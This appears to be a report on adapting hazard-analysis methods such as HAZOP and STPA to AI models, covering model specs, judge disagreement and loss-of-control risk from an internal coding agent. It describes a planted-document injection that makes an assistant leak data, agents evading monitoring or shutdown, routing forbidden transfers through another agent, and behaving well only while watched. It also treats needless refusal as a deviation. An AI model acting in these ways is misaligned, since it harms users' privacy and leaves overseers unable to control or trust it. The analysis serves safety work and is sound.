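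Some harms recur across uses, so analysing them once may save work. McDermid and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, with what aircraft engineers call particular risks. For example, when an engine breaks apart, the fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so engineers study that event separately.

McDermid and colleagues had a less encouraging experience with ordinary components. A car-industry standard lets engineers analyse a part independently of its use, and they describe trying this with an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors at the back only. Covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, which supports Khlaaf's argument.

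Testing the model on its own doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman to explain why. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses:

100 × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁶.

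After a billion uses, each fault in the first system has appeared about ten times on average, so the developer has seen nearly all of them. In the second system, the developer has seen only about 1% of the faults. A general-purpose model used for thousands of purposes may well resemble the second system. If it does, fixing the failures found in testing would barely change the failure rate.

These replies weaken the claim that a domain must always come first, but they don't provide another way to judge deviations. Without a domain, the developer can assess only whether the model has certain dangerous abilities, and these are far fewer than the things that could go wrong.

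### Guards and small domains

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that hazard analysis is feasible for AI with a specific function, because assessors can predict the hazards from the function and its surroundings. A narrow function also removes some hazards. For example, the developers of a medical-advice service can make it impossible to ask its language model about chemical weapons, because the service doesn't need such requests.

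They would then place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with guards, which are simpler systems that can check and override its actions. For a self-driving car, a guard could be conventional emergency braking. A single guard for all conditions would intervene too often or too crudely, so they propose dividing the operational design domain into smaller domains, each with its own guard. In heavy traffic, the guard could combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and adjust the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current conditions and select the guard. The detector has to be reliable, but recognising conditions is much easier than driving.

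A coding model could have a similar arrangement. For example, when the model edits a function that has tests, the guard would run them and reject any change that fails. When the model queries a live database, the guard would allow it to read but not write. In all other situations, a person would have to approve the action. The detector would check which file or connection is in use rather than rely on the model's account of what it is doing.

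Code suits this approach because other software can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a design if the design passes trustworthy verification tools. In 2022 this was far from practical for Codex, which wrote mainly in languages that Khlaaf and colleagues considered unsuitable for formal verification. Anthropic's 123 verified libraries suggest that it is now practical for some software. But a proof covers only the property that someone stated, and software without errors, such as a missile's guidance program, can still cause harm.

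Guards for ordinary text are weaker because judging a rewritten essay or a piece of advice requires understanding the situation, which usually takes another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that guardrails inside the language model can't replace external guards, because such guardrails rely on the same understanding of the situation as the model they are supposed to check. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to let customers connect external guards for their own domain. They also call for new methods of hazard analysis for AI, including "augmented guidewords" for the methods that use guidewords.

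### The BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins, McDermid and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two kinds of assessment in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded".

At the top level of the argument, the developers and operators justify how they have weighed safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Below this, they argue that the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, is safe. That argument depends on another about the model. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues that each worrying capability either can't lead to an unacceptable outcome or has controls that reduce the risk. A product built on a general-purpose model can use both this argument and one about its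 specific purpose.

Habli and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that safety depends on context, but they hold that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are concerning in any context. They recommend that developers establish with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, without calling the model safe or unsafe on that basis. The safety risk should then be assessed as soon as the model's use has been decided.

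Even capabilities that seem independent of context often assume one. For example, developers test whether a model could help a non-expert produce a known biological weapon. Habli and colleagues point out that harm would also require a person who wants to do this and has the resources. A HAZOP team would recognise this as a chain of causes, mostly outside the model.

Their approach also covers users who leave the declared domain, because the system argument has to show that the system remains sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. For a coding tool, this could mean showing what happens when a user asks for medical advice or connects the tool to a machine it was never meant to control.

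The researchers examined a model built specifically to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can be dangerous, so they counted changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, and the model recommended them in 35%. After the researchers changed the training to penalise large jumps, the model's figure fell to 8%. They could measure and reduce these changes because the task's stated context supplied a parameter, a limit and a group of clinicians for comparison.

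Nothing comparable exists yet for general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues describe safety arguments for these models as early-stage and lacking independent scrutiny. Under their scheme, the Codex row on safety-critical systems would be split into two pieces of work. OpenAI would test whether the model can write guidance software and restrict access if it can, while an aerospace company that wanted to use the model would analyse its own product. A group building a weapon in secret would submit no such analysis, so OpenAI's tests and restrictions would be the only obstacle.

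## A general-purpose model with no named use

A developer often has to analyse a general-purpose model before any customer has chosen a use for it. The developer then can't assess one operational design domain at a time, as Khlaaf recommends, and needs substitutes for HAZOP's nodes and design intent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard search method that could replace the nodes. The best candidate to replace the design intent is a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how a developer's models should act whatever the task.

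### Aspects in place of nodes

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a harmful chain of events is and how much damage it would do. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a series of failures will damage a reactor core. To assess a power grid, engineers can divide it into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network can't be divided into components this way, so they divide an AI system by its characteristics, which they call aspects.

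| Aspect category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tasks the system can perform | Planning; managing stored data |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Cybersecurity; biochemistry |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | Unrestricted internet access |
| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | Privacy; people's health; infrastructure; ecosystems |

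Wisakanto and colleagues describe a "bottleneck analysis" in which assessors take each aspect in turn, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for the system. This resembles applying the HAZOP guideword "more" to an ability. But in HAZOP "more" means more than the designer intended, and here nobody has stated an intended amount.

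The assessors also consider incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. HAZOP is suited to finding harm from incompetence. Its guidewords are weakest on harm from competence, which they can miss, as the Codex row about weapons showed. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, so their method is strongest on harms of that kind.

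They also argue against drawing a narrow boundary first. People who have to show that a system is safe may choose a conveniently narrower context than the one in which customers will use it, and so exclude some of the risks from the analysis. This is a fair objection to the operational design domain. A payroll company can list its six programmers and 900 employees and still overlook the programmer who pastes a friend's medical letter into the coding tool.

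### From a planted document to a leak

A risk pathway in this framework has six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that looks up stored documents before it answers.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its own store |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker supplies a document with false data or hidden instructions |
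| Intermediate step | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation | An ordinary question later brings the document back, and the assistant follows the instructions |
| Hazard next to the harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Someone's privacy and security |

Assessors can build such a pathway forwards from the ability or backwards from the harm. Working backwards from the leak, they would ask what could make the assistant send data out, and then how an outsider could influence what it reads.

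In a hypothetical example of the bottleneck analysis for this aspect, the assistant can search a company's files and send email. The assessors hold both abilities fixed and vary only how freely it adds documents to its store. If an employee approves each document, an attacker has to fool the employee. If the assistant stores every email attachment it receives, anyone who knows the address can plant a document. If it also stores its own summaries, a planted instruction can survive after someone deletes the original. The most important threshold is the point at which outsiders can add documents unchecked, so a safeguard belongs there.

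A HAZOP team could find the same hazard by taking "add a document" as a node, writing the intent as "store documents that an employee has approved", and applying "other than" to the source. The assessors needed no such intent, which is an advantage when nobody has written one. But they needed a document store, a way to send email and some data worth stealing. These belong to a product built around the model, so the assessors still had to include much of the deployment in their analysis. The framework lists the first two under affordances.

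Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to define the scope of the assessment at the start and to record the deployment context, the intended uses and the existing safeguards. The scope can be much wider than one product, but an assessor still has to assume some setting to trace a pathway to the end.

### What the claim to coverage rests on

The taxonomy has five levels: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of hazards, and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derived it from first principles by asking what any intelligent system needs to perceive its surroundings, process information and act. They aim for comprehensive structure in the top three levels. The individual hazards are only illustrative, and assessors have to add their own from incident databases, specialist lists and experts.

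The claim to coverage is therefore about which subjects assessors consider. They will consider stored data, biochemistry and internet access because each has an entry. An assessor can at least finish the list of aspects, which wasn't possible with the six broad sources in the Codex analysis. But a guideword gives a HAZOP team a specific deviation, whereas the entry "planning" gives an assessor only a subject. Two assessors could both complete the list and identify quite different hazards.

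Combinations of aspects are another limit. Logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access could together allow an attack that no two of them would allow. A taxonomy with 50 aspects, for example, would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest examining the pairs, but for larger groups they advise working from known and imagined threats instead of examining every group.

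They describe their approach as sampling, and accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their argument for the categories is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many hazards assessors find. When they described the spreadsheet tool, it was still an alpha version in initial user testing. A more convincing test would give the same system to several independent teams and compare their lists, or check an old assessment against the incidents that followed.

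The framework does solve one problem Khlaaf raised about likelihood. Assessors rate the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period, so nobody has to guess whether a probability applies to a request or a product's lifetime. They use broad bands of odds, and when they disagree, they compare their reasons and lean towards the highest reasonable estimate.

### The Model Spec as design intent

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This is awkward for a HAZOP team, which most needs a written intent in those situations.

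OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from a larger set of defaults. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Harm minimisation includes both hard rules and defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

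The table below, made for this report, applies guidewords to that rule. The parameter is refusal, meaning the model's decision to withhold help. The shoplifting rows adapt two examples from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, in which a model should not list effective methods for a thief but should tell a shop owner what to look out for.

| Guideword | Deviation | Example | What a reviewer needs to know |
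|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model refuses nothing | It explains how to make a nerve agent | What the answer contains |
| Less | Harmful compliance | It tells a thief how to defeat security tags | What the user plans to do, and how much the answer helps |
| More | Needless refusal | It won't tell a shop owner which tricks to look out for | Whether the user really owns a shop |
| Part of | The model refuses but supplies the content anyway | An apology, then the full method | What the answer contains |
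| As well as | The model refuses and adds an unfounded accusation | It calls the shop owner a thief | What the user had said |
| Reverse | The model answers the harmful half of a request and refuses the harmless half | It gives the method but not the safety warning | Which half is harmful |
| Other than | The model gives a faulty answer instead of refusing | It leaves out a step without saying so | The correct answer |
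| Late | An agent refuses after it has begun to act | It deletes the old customer records, then won't import new ones that look stolen | What the agent did, and in what order |

A team can write all eight rows without knowing who will use the model. The "late" row covers an agent that refuses halfway through a task, which can leave things worse than if it had finished or never started. This row is probably the least obvious, because people tend to think of a refusal as the safe outcome.

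To confirm a deviation under "no" or "part of", a reviewer mostly needs to read the answer. For "less" and "more", the reviewer also needs to know how much refusal is right, which depends on a user nobody can see. OpenAI accepted in 2024 that a thief could misuse tips for preventing theft, and classed this as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model. By that standard, an answer that gives the tips is correct even if a shop loses stock because of it.

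The new Spec could also help a team fill in the causes column. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that it lists three sources of risk: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Any of these could lead to harmful compliance, for example through a hidden instruction on a web page, a misread request or a user's lie. The previous version separated misaligned goals from execution errors, and Mowshowitz would have kept that distinction. A HAZOP team would probably want it too, because a spot check might catch a careless mistake but miss a model that behaves well only when someone is checking.

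According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". This alone doesn't disqualify the document as a design intent, since a design intent describes what should happen. It would be a more serious problem if competent readers interpreted the text differently from one another.

### Three hundred thousand dilemmas

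In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this on the April 2025 version of the Spec. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests in which an answer had to favour one value in a pair over the other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half.

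The models also rewrote each request in two versions, one leaning towards each value, because a user with strong opinions is harder to answer. This produced over 410,000 usable scenarios, from which Zhang and colleagues selected about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and placed the actual answers on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, six answers at 2 and six at 5 would give 1.5.

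At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Every request was designed to create a conflict, so these counts can't be used as rates for everyday use. The models also come from companies with different aims for them, so disagreement among all twelve is weak evidence about the text of any one specification.

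The five OpenAI models are more informative, since OpenAI meant all of them to follow the same Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received the full Spec and decided whether each answer complied with it, violated it or was ambiguous. The table counts an answer as flagged if most judges found it in violation or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Answers from the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
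|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one is flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five are flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row matters most. If the text is clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer should usually be acceptable. When the judges flag all five, the fault may lie in the Spec. Zhang and colleagues found direct conflicts in some of these cases. For example, when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had described the section "Stay in bounds" as covering every reason for refusal, but that section didn't list the risks in these requests.

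In HAZOP terms, this is worse than a vague limit. A cooling-water line has an acceptable flow between "less" and "more", but here the judges can classify every amount of refusal as too little or too much, so no amount counts as normal operation.

Another problem the study reports matters less for a hazard analysis. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the Spec, but a HAZOP intent can allow several answers. The team would still want a "part of" row for a refusal that offers no alternatives, because the user may be in danger.

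### How far the judges agreed

Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8% of the answers, or 72.3% on average. That sounds fairly good, but judges who flagged answers at random at the average rate of 40% would agree 52% of the time, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

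(0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

The judges achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the OpenAI scenarios with the most disagreement, they flagged all five answers in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. A team that used these judges to measure how often a deviation occurs could therefore get a result about five times as high by changing the voting rule.

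Zhang and colleagues give three cases in which judges read the same answer differently. The guidewords are added here.

| Request and answer | Complies, according to one judge | Violates the Spec, according to another | Guideword in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent wants a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model writes it | The course contains nothing false | Leaving out established science makes it inaccurate | Part of |
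| A user asks how a bank rates loan applications, and the model gives a simplified example | The example is clearly educational | It lacks the disclaimer required for financial advice | Part of |
| A user wants a great-grandmother's Holocaust account in slang and emojis, and the model declines | A conscientious employee may push back | Users may have their own material rewritten | More, applied to refusal |

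Unlike the clinical note, the home-school course has no transcript to determine which facts belong in it. The parent's request and the rule on accuracy call for different contents, so the Spec has to establish which takes precedence.

The judges were language models, so some of their disagreement may reflect their weaknesses rather than the wording. Zhang and colleagues checked the cases and attributed most of them to real differences of interpretation. No judge was consistently strict, which supports that view. For example, Sonnet flagged the home-school course but passed the loan example that o3 flagged.

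Even when models agree, the meaning of the text can still be disputed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the Spec allowed any topic and any point on a spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples the model was supposed to write a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. Someone could reply that the essay would have to contain false claims, while the business plan need not. The document gives some support to both readings.

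The percentages come from tests of older models against an older version of the Spec, so they may not hold for the 2026 version. OpenAI has since added more explanation, including a longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. A HAZOP team would have the same complaint, because it needs to know where the acceptable range stops and easy examples don't show that.

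### Firm prohibitions and rules of judgement

A firm prohibition works much better as a design intent. Under the new Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model must not get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Suppose an agent may not send files outside the company, and it asks a second agent with wider permissions to send one. This is an "other than" deviation in who acts. It is the same in a bank, a school or a hospital, and it would appear in a log of the agents' calls. A developer could write this worksheet row once and give it to every customer.

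The new section on human oversight should provide similar rows. According to KIberblick, the model must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. "No" applied to shutdown means the agent keeps running after the command, which no customer is likely to want.

Under the rule about what users would want on reflection, an agent asked to send an angry email may point out that the user could regret it, but must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Here "less" means that the agent sends the email without comment, and "more" means that it keeps raising objections. One reviewer may consider a single warning thoughtful and another may find it patronising, particularly if the user is a lawyer who has spent all morning on the wording. The guidewords help reviewers identify this disagreement, but the text of the rule doesn't settle it.

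The stress test supports this distinction only indirectly. It shows that readers dispute the rules of judgement, but not how well they would agree on the prohibitions, because it contained few truly dangerous requests about biology or chemistry. The models generating the scenarios often refused to write them.

A strict safeguard can reduce harmful compliance but also cause more needless refusals. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology because of a separate filter for biological risks, and some larger models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust because the request contained the technical term "unsafe". The row for a chemistry student's question about the nerve agent's family of compounds may be less clear than the row for the nerve agent itself.

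Other rules explicitly leave part of the intent to the user. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but says it may make little practical difference, since users could already permit a good deal. An agent that also deletes temporary files may therefore be deviating for one user but not for another who told it to tidy up. A HAZOP team can't complete the worksheet row for that deletion until it knows the instructions, which a bounded deployment would specify.

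A specification written around character may leave even more open. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic presents its constitution as a description of the kind of entity it wants Claude to be, and why. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Explaining the reasons may well help a model in a situation nobody foresaw, but a reviewer can check for a forbidden action more easily than for a lapse of character. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such specifications, and they list eight open problems.

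As with the vehicles' recognition errors, analysts cannot rate the severity of a row, even one that everyone accepts, until they know the setting in which the model will be used. If a model needlessly refuses to say how much paracetamol damages the liver, a novelist loses a few minutes, but a nurse on a poisons helpline may lose time that a patient needs. Likewise, the forbidden transfer between agents could expose a lunch menu or the records of every patient in a hospital.

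Under Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, a developer can still rate such a row by choosing a severe but plausible setting and estimating how likely it is. This is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but less useful for deciding which safeguard to build, because the helpline needs a fast answer from a verified source and the novelist needs no safeguard.

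## A coding agent inside an AI developer

AI developers use their own models to write code. Such an agent has a stated job, known users and a known set of tools, so it is closer to a bounded deployment than a model sold to the public is. But it may be able to change the software that the company uses to train and test its models, and it might deliberately act against its instructions. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent of this kind at a generic frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. They considered using HAZOP but decided against it.

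They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployments in time to prevent serious harm. An ordinary software bug counts only if it could plausibly contribute to such a loss. They reconstructed the scenario from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, so their findings describe a plausible company rather than any particular one.

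### Three methods in place of HAZOP

Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk models because there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps with probabilities, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate. They rejected fault trees and similar methods because these trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. They rejected HAZOP because, they write, it assumes "well-defined process nodes with clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics". They gave this reason in a single sentence and did not try the method.

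They used three other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a description of how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst lists who controls what and what feedback they receive, then looks for missing parts, unassigned responsibilities and poor coordination. In STPA, as in the calendar example, the analyst looks for control actions that could lead to a hazard and for their causes. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work as a set of linked activities whose results vary from day to day. The analyst asks whether ordinary variations could combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed.

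### Actions without a named controller

No developer publishes the kind of document STECA needs, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public sources. They turned it into a table of 21 rows, each with a controller, an action, the process it acts on and a feedback channel. In doing so, they found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items.

The public record was fairly detailed on technical controls such as access restrictions, monitoring and code review. The gaps there mostly concerned quantities, for example whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of changes. It was much thinner on who makes the decisions. Four actions had no named person or team:

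- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator

Californian law requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. The sources also didn't name anyone who writes the policies that the access controls and other restrictions enforce. Reviewers might then approve each exception on its merits while nobody tracks how many have built up.

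Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand deployment by authorising temporary use before a full audit, but that nobody has the authority to reduce it. However, according to their own table, the same officer also has authority over scaling decisions, including the power to restrict the scope of deployment. This leaves a narrower gap, which is that the sources name nobody who can pause a model already in use.

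They acknowledge that a company may well have such a person and not publish the fact, so their list is a set of questions to put to a developer. A HAZOP team would have trouble producing this list because HAZOP needs a complete design to start from. STECA treats gaps in the description as results, which makes it useful to an outsider who can't see the design.

### From a mismatch to a constraint

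For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. It could lead to any of the six losses, including theft of proprietary information and loss of human control over the codebase. They reversed this hazard to get a constraint, that the safeguards must match the model's capabilities and autonomy, and added two more constraints for cases where the first is not met.

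| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Prevent the mismatch | Safeguards match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times |
| Respond to a mismatch | Detect it, then upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover |
| Recover after a loss | Halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and don't resume until the safeguards are validated against the capabilities it has shown |

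The first constraint adds little to the statement of the hazard, and there is no common scale for comparing safeguards with capabilities. Ordinary software couldn't check this constraint, although it could check the calendar agent's rules. The second constraint is more useful because it implies several jobs. Someone has to measure what the model can do, notice that it has outgrown the safeguards, and have the authority to restrict it. The STECA analysis had already found that the public sources name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model in use.

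One unsafe control action listed under this hazard is the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team might have to wait for approval to act, or the warning might be delayed in a queue. In both cases the command is correct and no component has broken. Where the public sources specify the delay between the end of an interaction and human review, they put it at around 30 minutes. An agent that made an edit every 20 seconds would make 90 edits in that time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to deal with, because AI can work much faster than the people controlling it.

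The analysis links hazards to actions loosely, however. Of its 22 unsafe control actions, 18 list the mismatch hazard. One of these is stopping an agent that is working normally, and it is hard to see how that would leave the safeguards too weak. Stopping a harmful agent too late is also among the 18, but the safety team's failure to stop it at all is not. A separate hazard, agents working faster than their overseers can respond, seems to fit the late stop best. The table doesn't link the two, so an engineer using it to find everything relevant to slow oversight would miss the clearest example.

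### How safeguards weaken in normal use

The FRAM analysis covers six activities, such as writing code with the agent, reviewing changes and setting policy. Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from the links between them:

- Several safeguards loosen over the same months because staff face the same pressures, such as too many alerts and too much code to review.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, while the monitoring remains calibrated to the old one.
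- The agent's code and tests accumulate until they become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code, and check that the two agree instead of assessing the code independently.

HAZOP is weakest on the first of these, because a team examines one deviation at a time and ignores values inside the acceptable range. Suppose three independent checks each miss 5% of harmful changes, and the company accepts a miss rate of up to 20% for each. All three miss the same change with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If each check slips to 15%, still within the limit, that probability rises 27-fold to 0.15³, or about one in 300. Chambers's guideword "drift" could prompt the team to ask about each check, but they would still have to consider all three together.

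An analyst using guidewords could find the sudden change more easily, because it is nearly the same deviation as deploying the calendar agent's new model too early.

These patterns are still hypotheses, because FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work should be done. They also had to override the method's assumption that technology varies little, since a language model's output varies as much as a person's. They dropped two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

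### The same tool calls under guidewords

HAZOP does need well-defined nodes and a clear intent, as the objection says, but Carlucci and colleagues had to supply something similar for STPA. They drew the boundary around the company, assumed a set of existing safeguards, and kept the model abstract because a full account of monitoring, review and access control would have been too dense to work with. The resulting model has three controllers (the safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions, which a HAZOP team could use as nodes.

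The analysis also depends on intent. One unsafe action is running commands beyond "the scope of assigned task", which nobody can identify without knowing the task. Others refer to a "valid task instruction" or to a model that is "operating normally". STPA analysts judge an action by whether it leads to a hazard, but in this analysis they often had to refer to intent just to describe the action.

The table lists all six unsafe actions that the analysis gives for the agent itself, followed by three deviations worked out for this report. The guidewords were also added for this report.

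| Agent's action | Guideword | Deviation | In the STPA table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | No | Writes nothing despite a valid instruction | Yes |
| Write code | As well as | Includes a vulnerability or other harmful content | Yes |
| Write code | Before | Starts before it has the complete specification | Yes |
| Write code | After | Continues after an engineer has cancelled the task | Yes |
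| Run commands | No | Doesn't run a command the task needs | Yes |
| Run commands | As well as | Runs commands beyond the task | Yes |
| Write code | Part of | Changes a function but not the programs that depend on it | No |
| Run commands | Before | Deletes old records before copying them | No |
| Run commands | Less, applied to duration | Stops a data conversion halfway, leaving two formats | No |

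STPA has separate types for wrong order and wrong duration, so its analysts could have found the last two rows. The duration column is empty for all seven control actions. That makes sense for a command to stop the agent, which takes effect at once, but not for a data conversion, which can run for hours. Carlucci and colleagues say they covered only a subset of the possible unsafe actions, so the blanks are due more to the study's partial coverage than to the limits of STPA.

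The other 16 unsafe actions are taken by people, who may stop the agent, correct it or change its permissions at the wrong moment. A HAZOP limited to tool calls would miss all of them. STPA also leads analysts to consider what can go wrong after a correct decision. The study groups its causes into 35 general scenarios, and in 16 of these the right command either doesn't get through or doesn't have the expected effect. For example, the safety team may stop the agent after other systems have already picked up its faulty code.

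A HAZOP team could find this case by making "stop the agent" a node. If the intent is that the agent stops within a minute and none of its harmful work takes effect, the guideword "part of" suggests a deviation in which the agent stops but its code keeps spreading. But the team has to think of including that node. An STPA analyst has to draw the controllers and their feedback before looking for unsafe actions, and so is less likely to overlook the safety team. This is a better reason to prefer STPA than HAZOP's need for nodes and intent.

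Direct evidence is lacking on whether HAZOP or STPA finds more. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an AI system and found causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. HAZOP is also structured, so that result doesn't favour either method.

### When the agent deviates on purpose

The other part of the objection concerns "adversarial dynamics". HAZOP teams normally look for causes such as worn parts and human mistakes, whereas an agent that pursues its own aim might respond to the safeguards. The HILLS researchers used the guideword "perturbed" for data altered by an outside attacker, but in the coding example the possible adversary is the agent under study.

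A worksheet row can also cover a deliberate deviation by the agent. Deviations are measured against the intent of the people who built and instructed the agent, even if the agent has a different aim. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to fix a date error in the billing module and change nothing else, and it also edits the payroll module. The guideword is "as well as" whatever the agent's reason for the extra edit, but the other entries in the row depend on that reason.

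| Column | The agent misread the task | The agent did it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Two modules have similar names | The agent is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it |
| Consequence | Some wages are wrong until someone notices | The agent may choose the edit for its effect |
| Likelihood | Past edits give a usable rate | Past edits may be a poor guide, because the agent may have behaved well while people were watching |
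| Safeguard | The agent's explanation helps a reviewer spot the mistake | The explanation may be false |
| Action | Name the module more clearly | Give the agent write access to the billing module only |

Likelihood is the hardest entry to estimate. If two independent checks each miss 10% of faulty changes, together they miss 1%. This figure assumes that mistakes occur without regard to the checks. If an agent could recognise that 1% in advance and submitted only such changes, the checks would miss every one. Chambers's multiplication for the factory vehicle already required safeguards to fail independently of one another. With a deliberate agent, their failures must also be independent of the agent's choices.

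STPA does not remove this difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues include writing harmful code as an unsafe action, which covers deliberate backdoors, but the only general scenario they link to it is excessive trust based on past performance. They attribute commands beyond the task to a misread scope or information taken from the wrong context. Their analysis therefore explains the agent's two most worrying actions as errors. Some of their other scenarios, such as false or fabricated feedback, would fit an agent acting on purpose. An analyst could add more, but the idea for them would have to come from somewhere other than the four types of unsafe action.

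They acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would break that assumption. None of their four patterns requires such an agent. They rejected HAZOP partly because it doesn't address adversaries, but at least one of the methods they chose has the same weakness.

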